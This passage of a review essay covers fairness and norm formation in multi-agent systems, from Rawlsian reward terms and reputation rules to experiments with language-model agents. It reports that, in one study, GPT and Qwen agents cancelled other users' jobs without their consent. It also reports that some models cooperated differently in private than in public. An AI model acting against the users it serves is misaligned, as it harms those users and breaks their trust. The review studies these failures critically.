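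| Society | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | Total | Gini index | Survival in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 | 0.43 | 95.1 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 | 0.48 | 100.6 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 | 0.42 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 | 0.38 | 94.8 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 | 0.37 | 106.9 |

Maximin agents hardly helped their worst-off member, though they were rewarded for doing so. That member had 2.09 berries, compared with 2.06 among egoists, and a smaller share of the total. Maximin agents collected 15% more berries in total and survived 12% longer. Most of the increase in the total corresponds to the longer survival, since they collected about 0.75 berries per step and egoists about 0.73.

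Egalitarian agents did best for the worst-off but had the lowest total. Utilitarian agents collected more than egoists but were the most unequal, so self-interest did not produce the least fair society in this comparison. The inequality among utilitarian agents fits their sanction, which gives them no reason to share because a throw does not change the sum of well-being.

The minimum can be a weak signal because helping one of several equally poor agents doesn't raise it. Suppose four agents have 2, 2, 10 and 26 berries, each worth one unit of well-being, and ignore the health they lose over time. If the richest agent throws a berry to one of the two poorest, the outcomes become 3, 2, 10 and 25. The minimum is still 2, so a maximin agent gets no bonus. An egalitarian agent gets one because the total distance from the average falls from 32 to 30.

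| Action | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest agent picks a berry | + | 0 | − | 0 |
| The richest agent throws a berry to one of the two poorest | 0 | 0 | + | ⅓ |
| One of the two poorest agents picks a berry | + | 0 | + | ⅔ |

The last column gives PriENE's sanction as a fraction of the full bonus. With averaging, one principle can produce a sanction when another produces none, but principles can also cancel each other out, as they do when the richest agent picks another berry.

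Philosophers have refined maximin into a rule called leximin, which compares the next-worst-off whenever the worst-off are equally badly off, as Gibson explains in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*. Leximin ranks outcomes of 6, 6 and 2 above outcomes of 55, 5 and 2, while maximin ranks them equally. A leximin agent would approve of the throw in the example, because the second-lowest outcome rises from 2 to 3. Neither RAWL-E nor PriENE uses leximin.

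Woodgate and Ajmeri describe these results as preliminary and give no significance tests or measures of spread. The gap of 0.01 between the Gini indices of PriENE and egalitarian agents could easily be noise, as could the gap of 0.03 berries between maximin and egoism. Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE did better than each single principle on the measure where that principle might be expected to do best. This is true of the pairs they chose, but egalitarian agents had a higher minimum than PriENE, and maximin agents had a higher total. Woodgate later writes that PriENE societies had higher fairness and sustainability than single-principle societies, which overlooks both exceptions.

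### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Even if an agent follows maximin perfectly, its designers have to justify choosing that principle. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) defends a version called the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He rejects the idea that larger advantages for many people can make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. He argues that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the difference principle. Many participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments did choose to help the worst-off.

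Harsanyi thought a rational person behind the veil would choose differently. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight with a tiny risk of death. Someone who always avoids the worst possible outcome would have to take the dull job, however small the risk.

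If death has a value of 0, the New York job 30 and the Chicago job 80, then the Chicago job has an expected value of 80(1 − p), where p is the probability of a fatal crash. That is more than 30 as long as p is below 62.5%. A maximin reasoner would refuse the Chicago job even if p were one in a billion. Harsanyi proposed that people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which leads to the principle of maximising average utility.

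Harsanyi also objects to maximin as a moral principle. Suppose a society has some resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can use them to teach advanced mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or to give a person with a severe mental disability training that would bring only a trivial improvement. The difference principle would favour the training. Harsanyi concludes that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in some way, such as in health, wealth or talent.

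The berry gardens can't test this objection, because a berry is worth the same to every agent, and giving one to the worst-off never lowers the total. That would change if one agent digested berries poorly and gained only one step of life from each instead of ten. Each berry thrown to this agent would lower the total by nine steps. RAWL-E's sanction would still be 0.4, because it doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, so the other agents would still earn more immediate reward by feeding this agent than by eating.

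### Rules for institutions and rules for agents

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replies that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". His reasons for the fairness standard do not rely on the decision rule, so the Chicago flight example does not count against them.

He also limits the standard to a society's basic institutions, such as its property law and tax system, and does not apply it to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved, and that any line between large and small cases would be hard to draw. He accepted maximin as a convenient approximation in the theory of taxation, but not as a fundamental principle of morality.

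Rawls's restriction is a problem for RAWL-E, which applies maximin to every throw of a berry. Applying his theory more strictly would mean setting fair rules for who gets which allotment, or what share of a rich harvest its owner should pass on. Agents could then pursue their own goals within those rules. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, by contrast, argued that a just society also needs people to care about equality in their everyday choices, since the talented could otherwise demand high rewards for work that helps the poor. RAWL-E is closer to Cohen's view than to Rawls's.

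RAWL-E also includes only part of Rawls's theory. As *Towards Just AI Systems* explains, his principle of equal basic liberties takes priority over the difference principle, so a society may not restrict political freedom even to make its poorest members richer. An agent that considers only the minimum would accept such a trade if it raised the well-being of the worst-off, as its designers measured it. Gibson likewise calls maximin and leximin only loosely Rawlsian.

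In his later work, Rawls defended the difference principle with an idea of reciprocity, under which everyone should gain from inequality, including those who gain least. According to Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls measures these gains against an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring them against people's present situation in an unjust society would preserve the unequal bargaining power that past injustice produced.

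RAWL-E's formula compares the minimum with its level before the agent acted, so a stable unequal norm gets a sanction of zero. Comparing with equal division instead would show the light agent 20 points short in every encounter under the 70–30 norm.

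## Reputation and sanctions: changing the rules instead of the agents

Designers can add a maximin term only to agents they control. Another approach leaves agents self-interested and changes what happens to them when they help or harm others. For example, if agents help only those with a good public record, helping others becomes worthwhile. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, because the agent that returns the favour is not the one that received it.

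### How a judging rule works

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied whether reputations can also make outcomes fair between groups. In their model, agents meet in random pairs. One agent, the donor, decides whether to give up 1 point so that the other receives 5. An observer then gives the donor a good or bad reputation, which everyone can see. Ninety per cent of the agents belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority, but the agents are otherwise identical.

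The donor's new reputation depends on whether it helped and on the recipient's reputation. Four well-known rules assign the donor the same reputation when the recipient's is good, but differ when it is bad.

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SternJudging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| SimpleStanding | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
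| ImageScoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose a minority agent has to decide whether to help a majority agent with a bad reputation. Under SternJudging, if it refuses, it saves a point and gets a good reputation. If it helps, it loses a point and gets a bad reputation, so the next donor it meets will probably refuse to help it. Under Shunning, it gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

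If a society uses SternJudging within groups and Shunning between them, Shunning applies to 90% of a minority agent's encounters but only 10% of a majority agent's. Suppose all agents help good recipients and refuse bad ones, with 1% errors in acting and judging. The model's equations then give good reputations to about 98% of the majority and 96% of the minority. Swapping the two rules leaves the majority worse off, with good reputations for 84% of the majority and 98% of the minority. Either group can be worse off because the harsher rule applies to it more often, even though the rules don't name either group.

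### Which rules make cooperation stable and fair

Smit and Santos tested all 65,536 combinations of a norm, a majority strategy and a minority strategy. A combination is stable if no single agent can gain by changing its strategy.

| Majority | Minority | Stable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | Refuses everyone | 256 |
| Ignores group labels | Ignores group labels | 18 |
| Treats the groups differently | Refuses everyone | 68 |
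| Treats the groups differently | Treats the groups differently | 10 |

Universal refusal is stable under every norm. The most cooperative and fair outcomes require SternJudging or SimpleStanding both within and between groups. Agents then help in 97% of encounters, and both groups have the same average payoff. The within-group and between-group rules can differ, so a norm that judges insiders and outsiders differently can still produce equal outcomes. Using ImageScoring for everyone leads to universal refusal. Fairness is measured as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's, so universal refusal gets a perfect score because everyone is equally badly off.

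Some norms support cooperation only within the majority, while the minority helps nobody. Without errors, and counting one encounter as donor and one as recipient, majority agents average 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 3.6 points and minority agents get nothing. If everyone helped everyone, each agent would get 4. Since the majority is also worse off than it would be under full cooperation, this is exclusion rather than exploitation.

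A minority cannot sustain cooperation on its own if the majority refuses everyone. A reputation lasts until the agent's next decision as donor, and on average the agent is a recipient once in that time. Only 10% of potential donors belong to the minority, so a good reputation brings at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, less than the 1 point the agent gives up to earn it. For a majority agent facing a minority that refuses everyone, the same calculation gives 4.5 points.

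### Whether learners reach the fair outcomes

Smit and Santos then trained 45 majority agents and five minority agents by reinforcement learning, with a benefit of 10 points instead of 5. Each agent credited any help it received to its own last decision as donor. The table compares the stability analysis with averages over 50 runs from their appendix.

| Rule within groups / between groups | Cooperation: predicted | Cooperation: learned | Fairness: predicted | Fairness: learned |
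|---|---|---|---|---|
| SternJudging / SternJudging | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| SternJudging / SimpleStanding | 0.97 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| SternJudging / Shunning | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| SimpleStanding / SimpleStanding | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

SimpleStanding looked as good as SternJudging in theory, but learners under it hardly cooperated. Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict rule. They describe SternJudging's results as close to ideal, which is true of fairness but not of cooperation, since agents still refused to help in about a third of encounters. When benefits were smaller, success depended on how many agents started out helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

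The model assumes that everyone sees the same reputations, but earlier research found that private information can undermine cooperation. Deciding whether to help a whole group adds another difficulty, because one member's bad reputation can deprive the others of help. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), cooperation in groups is stable only if agents help when every member has a good reputation and stop when any member has a bad one.

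### Paying agents to do unpopular work

Some necessary jobs earn nothing, so a self-interested agent avoids them. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023) simulated a settlement whose members repeatedly choose to be hunters, foragers, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting earns the most, at 6 points, but only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing, although waste and attacks can wipe out everyone else's earnings. Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers.

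The researchers added rules for transferring points between neighbours according to their roles. A search program changed these rules at random and kept changes that raised the group's average payoff, after a small deduction for each rule. Under one norm it found for a settlement with waste but no attacks, hunters took 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and gave 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters would receive 4.8 points, and a hunter with one cleaner nearby would keep 5.4.

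That wage splits the points almost equally, but the search did not aim for equality. Transfers don't change the total, so two norms that lead agents to choose the same roles get the same score however they divide the points. A much lower wage would have scored as well if it had still attracted enough cleaners. Yaman and colleagues note that agents settle into stable roles, so researchers could also use the model to study inequality between classes.

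Groups with these sanctions earned more than groups of altruists, who learned from their neighbours' average payoff, and more than groups whose agents weighted their own payoff and their neighbours' equally. This directly compares changing the rules with changing the agents' objectives, but the search tuned the rules to each environment while the altruists' objectives stayed fixed. The search was also unreliable in a second game, about a shared pasture. In two of that game's five environments, it found norms under which agents used the pasture sustainably in only four of 30 runs and seven of 30 runs, respectively.

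Agents in this model choose their roles but cannot refuse the transfers, which therefore work like a tax. A self-interested hunter that could refuse would keep its 0.60. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that such sanctions can steer agents towards any behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson found for punishment.

### Telling and hinting

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested reactions milder than sanctions in a simulated epidemic. A norm forbids infected agents from visiting a park, café or clinic. Healthy agents can force an offender into quarantine, tell it what penalty it risks, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. The offender treats being told as half a sanction and a hint as 30% of one.

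The researchers set the total probability of a reaction at 38% in every society that had reactions, to keep the amount of information equal. One of these societies used only sanctions, and the others replaced almost half of the sanctions with milder reactions.

| Reactions | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Died | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| Sanctions | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
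| Sanctions and tells | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Sanctions and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

All four kinds of enforcement led more than 90% of infected agents to stay at home. The society with hints stood out mainly for its vaccination rate, although no norm required vaccination. Tzeng and colleagues say its agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but the experiment does not show why hints helped them learn this when tells did not.

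Agents in the societies with hints or emotions also got extra rewards or penalties depending on whether they complied, which the researchers compare to pleasure and guilt. The societies with hints and tells therefore differ in both enforcement and the agents' objectives. Guilt alone cannot explain the result, since the society with emotions had it too and did worse. The simulation also assumes that all messages are honest and that agents understand them. Tzeng and colleagues did not measure how evenly agents shared the burden of staying at home.

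### Tracing harmful norms in large networks

Designers may also want to correct a harmful pattern after it has formed. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that records agents' actions in a tamper-evident log and raises an alarm when a measure such as inequality drifts from its usual level. The system then estimates which agents contributed most to the drift and either reduces their rewards or adds a filter that blocks forbidden actions.

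Across 324 combinations of settings in two games, the system reduced violations by a median of 11.9% and raised total welfare by a median of 0.4% compared with ordinary reinforcement learners. Its effect on inequality was mixed. The table gives results for a game in which agents request shares of a limited resource and requests above a threshold count as violations. The last column is for a simple cap that blocks such requests.

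| Agents | Violations: ordinary learners | Violations: with the system | Gini: ordinary learners | Gini: with the system | Gini: with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 41% | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.161 |
| 50 | 75% | 63% | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 71% | 63% | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.093 |

With 50 or 100 agents, the system made allocations less equal, possibly because it restrained only the agents it identified as responsible while others kept taking too much. The cap cannot identify who is responsible, but it eliminated violations and produced higher welfare and lower inequality in all three cases. With 500 agents and no saboteurs, the system reduced violations by only 1.5%.

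Nearly all of the improvement came from the safety filters, which altered the agents' decisions directly. Reward penalties alone left violations almost unchanged. The system also checks only for harms that designers have specified. Alqithami gives the example of requiring a Gini index below 0.3, but a 70–30 split between two agents has an index of 0.2 and would pass.

### Revising norms as values change

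A rule that suits a group may stop suiting it as members join, leave or change their minds. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose keeping a system's norms aligned with its members' values. The organisation would revise norms that conflict with those values, and members would reconsider their values if the conflicts persisted. The proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments yet.

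The paper proposes measuring misalignment for individuals, groups and the whole system, and finding the thresholds at which a change in values forces a norm to change, or a norm changes people's values. It also suggests letting agents test norms through small, justified violations, which could supply the deliberate deviations that self-interested learners do not make on their own.

Norms that align with agents' values could still be unfair, because the agents who lose under an exploitative norm might come to accept it. Averaging alignment across the system could also hide a minority's objections. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise this second problem and want group measures to account for differences between majority and minority values.

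### Rules compared with objectives

| Approach | What someone must observe | Who chooses the rule or objective | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (Smit and Santos) | Actions, reputations and group labels | The system's designers | Learners settle on refusing everyone, or one group bears a harsher rule |
| Transfers between roles (Yaman and colleagues) | Neighbours' roles | A search for the highest average payoff | The search finds no useful norm, or sets low wages |
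| Tells and hints (Tzeng and colleagues) | Where others are and whether they seem ill | The designers set the initial norm | Agents lie or misunderstand |
| Adaptive accountability (Alqithami) | Logs of actions and rewards | The system's designers | It blames the wrong agents or misses an unlisted harm |
| Changed objectives | Other agents' outcomes | Each agent's designer | Selfish agents exploit considerate ones |

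Judging actions requires less private information than measuring well-being. An agent using SternJudging does not need to know how rich or hungry its partner is. Without that information, however, a reputation system can reward cooperation even when its benefits are unequal.

Rules have a clearer advantage when other companies build some of the agents. A designer cannot make another company's agent feel guilt, but can make selfishness unprofitable for it. If an agent that never helps joined a large population in which everyone else follows SternJudging, it would have a good reputation only about 3% of the time. With a benefit of 5 points, it would average about 0.14 points, compared with 3.9 for the others. Helpers could refuse to help it without harming their own reputations, whereas the guilty agents in Clean Up kept working for selfish ones.

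This protection depends on how the other agents respond to reputation. In *SODE* (2026), language-model agents generally cooperated more with partners of high reputation, but models trained to reason step by step responded differently from models trained only to follow instructions. The latter sometimes cooperated more in private than in public, so the prospect of being judged did not reliably make them more cooperative.

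Central rules also give more power to whoever sets them. A mistake in a shared judging rule affects everyone, whereas a mistake in one agent's objective affects only that agent and those it meets. For example, if the rule treated a light agent's demand for an equal share as bad behaviour, the agent would lose its reputation as well as the 30 points it already gives up by breaking the 70–30 norm.

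## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the artificial agents described so far began with no knowledge of any norm and learned from a reward. In a language-model agent, a program sends the model a description of the situation and treats its reply as a move, a message or a command. The model starts with human norms learned from its training text, but its weights usually stay fixed during an experiment, so it adapts only to what the prompt contains, such as a short history of play. Researchers also tend to fill a group with copies of one model, which often respond alike.

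### How a shared name forms

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents form conventions without central direction. In its naming game, a program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt lists an agent's last five encounters and includes an instruction to maximise its own points, but doesn't mention a wider group.

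Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The shared letter is a convention in the strict sense, because an agent that chooses M when everyone else chooses Q loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

All the letters were equally good, yet agents settled on some far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. A preference appeared by the third encounter. Agents that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Later encounters reinforced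 M's advantage. Testing agents individually would not have revealed this bias, because it depends on histories that arise only when agents interact.

Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the group ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. A letter the model favoured was harder to replace, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

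The payoffs cannot explain this range, because an agent that always chose its best reply would switch once three of its last five partners had used the other letter, whichever letter that was. How entrenched these conventions were therefore depended on the model's biases.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Flint and colleagues, which reported that those leanings matter more in larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Chance decided which road would wait in the crossroads example, but the model's training could decide it in a large group of copies. In both naming studies, every agent earned the same from either option, so the studies do not show whether language models would settle on an exploitative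 norm. If the options favoured different agents, a leaning towards one word could determine who gained.

### Following the crowd

Agents also converge when they gain nothing by agreeing. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models. Every agent began with one of two arbitrary options. Agents then took turns seeing all the others' choices and choosing again, with no reward, no memory and no instruction to agree. Most models tended to pick the more popular option, and small differences could grow until the whole group agreed.

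The strength of this tendency determined how large a group could get before agreement became very unlikely. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. A dissenter would have lost nothing, so these patterns are not conventions in the strict sense. De Marzo warns that conformity alone could lead a group of individually well-behaved agents into a harmful state.

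Conformity can also override agents' own judgement. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents from 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs after reading their lyrics. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who judged alone. This was true of 12 models, and of all 13 when agents also saw the songs ranked by popularity. On average, the models strayed several times further from independent judgement than people had in a similar experiment, although the songs and task differed.

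More capable models followed the crowd less in this study, whereas in De Marzo's study they could keep larger groups in agreement. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent choosing between meaningless options can base its choice only on what the majority chose, while one that has read the lyrics can have its own reasons to disagree.

Some of this conformity seems to come from human text. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when they had a social reason, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. A language model has no career to protect, so Anagnou and Salge call its apparent concern an emulated stake, meaning one inherited from people through training.

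### Punishing the punishers

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, adapted Axelrod's metanorms game for seven GPT-4 agents that could talk to one another. Each agent could take a test worth about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. All the agents then learned who had cheated, and as they talked, any of them could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

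The researchers told the agents how bold and how vengeful to be. In ten runs with agents high in both traits, punishment varied. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, cheaters retaliated against an agent that had punished one of them. In another two, almost everyone cheated, and the group saw those who punished cheating as disrupting order and punished them for it.

This result fits Boyd and Richerson's theory that punishment can protect almost any norm, but the evidence comes from two runs with agents told to be bold and vengeful. Horiguchi and colleagues also list no loss to others from cheating among the payoffs, so this norm may not have harmed the group.

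A further experiment used short personality descriptions instead of numerical traits, and high-scoring agents passed their descriptions on. One of the five populations kept a high rate of cheating, while two others soon eliminated it. Populations using the same model and starting with similar personalities could therefore develop opposite norms.

### Fishing without knowing the payoffs

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource, discuss it and reflect on the results. Cooperation improved when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The agents had information about how their actions affected their payoffs, so a model could have used strategies from its training data. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues therefore built a fishing game that does not give agents the payoff formula (*The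 Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, 2025).

After each round's harvest, the stock grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K)

where R is the number of fish left, K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. If K is 100 and half the fish are left, a rich lake (r = 0.6) gains 15 fish and a harsh one (r = 0.2) gains 5. Agents use up a fixed amount of food per round, so they can starve by fishing too little. They see how some of their peers are doing, can punish one another at a cost, and vote on a norm written in plain language. Each agent starts with a belief that is either altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

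A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds. In the rich lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, especially if they started out selfish. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its proposed norms quickly and later raised the fishing effort cautiously, while GPT-4o hardly changed the norms it proposed. In the harsh lake, altruistic beliefs helped the larger models last longer, but most smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs.

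Voting on norms helped more than seeing how peers were doing. Across three models, groups lasted 27 rounds on average with voting alone, 18 with information about peers alone, and 16 with neither. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate whoever is doing best in the short term, which would spread overfishing. Voting helped GPT-4o much less. Its groups lasted 17 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32 for the other two models. The main measures, survival and efficiency, do not capture how evenly agents shared the catch.

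Models differ in other games too. In a donor game that Anagnou and Salge describe, cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of how current models behave.

### When copies crowd one road

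Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured who bears the cost when agents think alike. Every day, each commuter in their game chooses one of two identical roads. If n of the N commuters choose a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

so an even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes. In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning switched off, received the same message each day. When it named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that never came.

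With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, trips take about 95 minutes on the crowded road and 25 on the other. If one agent switched from the crowded road, its trip would take about 26 minutes, saving 69. The agents saw their own slow times every day, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds tested. Unlike the low group in the bargaining model, these agents could have escaped their losses individually, so the pattern is neither a convention nor an exploitative norm.

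Under the same warning, groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes. The researchers then mixed people and agents.

| AI agents | People | Average trip: agents | Average trip: people | Average trip: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 15 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 67 | 57 | 62 |
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 44 | 71 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | – | 96 |

The people knew that some of the players were AI agents, but not how many. In the groups with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, choosing it 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. Compared with an even split of all 20 commuters, each agent lost about 20 minutes and each person saved about 16.

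However, by taking the emptier road, the people helped the agents as well as themselves. The agents' trips took 80 minutes, but would have taken 90 if the five people had divided themselves evenly between the roads. If real users had to make the trips their agents chose, those who delegated could still have longer trips than those who chose for themselves, even while the group's average improved.

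The warning's effect depended on the model. It added only about three minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reasoning reduced the average for GPT-5.4 mini to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Its trips averaged about 90 minutes with either message, so more reasoning does not reliably solve the problem.

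Ezaki and colleagues also tested simple learners that estimate each road's travel time from experience. Without a daily message, these learners split almost evenly between the roads, whereas nearly all the GPT agents switched roads every day, and their travel time averaged 96 minutes. When both kinds of agent received the previous day's travel times, the learners split less evenly than the GPT agents.

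Language-model agents can also abandon an established pattern much faster than the cars at the crossroads, which needed thousands of steps to reverse theirs. When the researchers replaced plain travel times with the tip and warning, every agent avoided the recommended road on the first day. Changing the message back broke the pattern just as fast, although trips improved only after several more rounds. A pattern among such agents may look entrenched only because the agents keep reading the same text.

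### Leaving capacity idle

A second study by the same team, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, shows more directly how identical information leads to crowding. In its main test, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

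min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. A has just recovered from a failure, and all the agents see a record of a successful request there.

Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. But four of the five models sent nearly all their requests to A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. When the other eight agents choose A, an agent has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

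The nine agents receive the same prompt and cannot see one another's choices, so each chooses A with the same probability. Even the best shared probability, about 74%, gives an average of only 7.4 jobs. The agents must differ in some way to do better, so the researchers added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
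|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same share of all requests to A whether the agents in a group had the same number or different ones. Different numbers helped because they spread those requests within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, whatever its number, so using different numbers does not work for every model.

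Crowding A was inefficient but not exploitative, because a lottery decided which jobs A rejected and no agent profited from B being idle. The remedy could still affect fairness. Fresh random numbers would spread the worse option across agents over time, but a permanent label, like the dark and light labels in the bargaining model, could give it to the same agents every time.

### One agent for each user

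The agents in the road and server games all had the same kind of goal. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a real society of agents needs members that can pursue their own objectives even when these conflict with the group's. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to this by giving each agent a different user. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The team members in the table could exchange messages.

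| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

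Agents in larger teams often did nothing. When the researchers increased the number of users sharing a computing budget from four to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

Some agents raised total value at other users' expense. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.6 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. Another language model judged whether users had consented. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference would look beneficial if only total welfare were measured. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. Each run covered a single night, which is too short to show whether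 such interference would become a norm or whether the same users would keep losing.

The burden could also fall on one person with an unusual need. In a fourth set of tasks, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured these requests about twice as often as teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

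Bad timing seems to explain much of this loss. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but could see it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. An agent can therefore disadvantage another user without any selfish aim.

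A team does not always need a coordinator. Giving every clinic agent three instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95.3%. However, Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may have no leader or common instructions. If the agents belong to different owners, nobody may have the authority to instruct them all.

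### What AI groups choose behind a veil of ignorance

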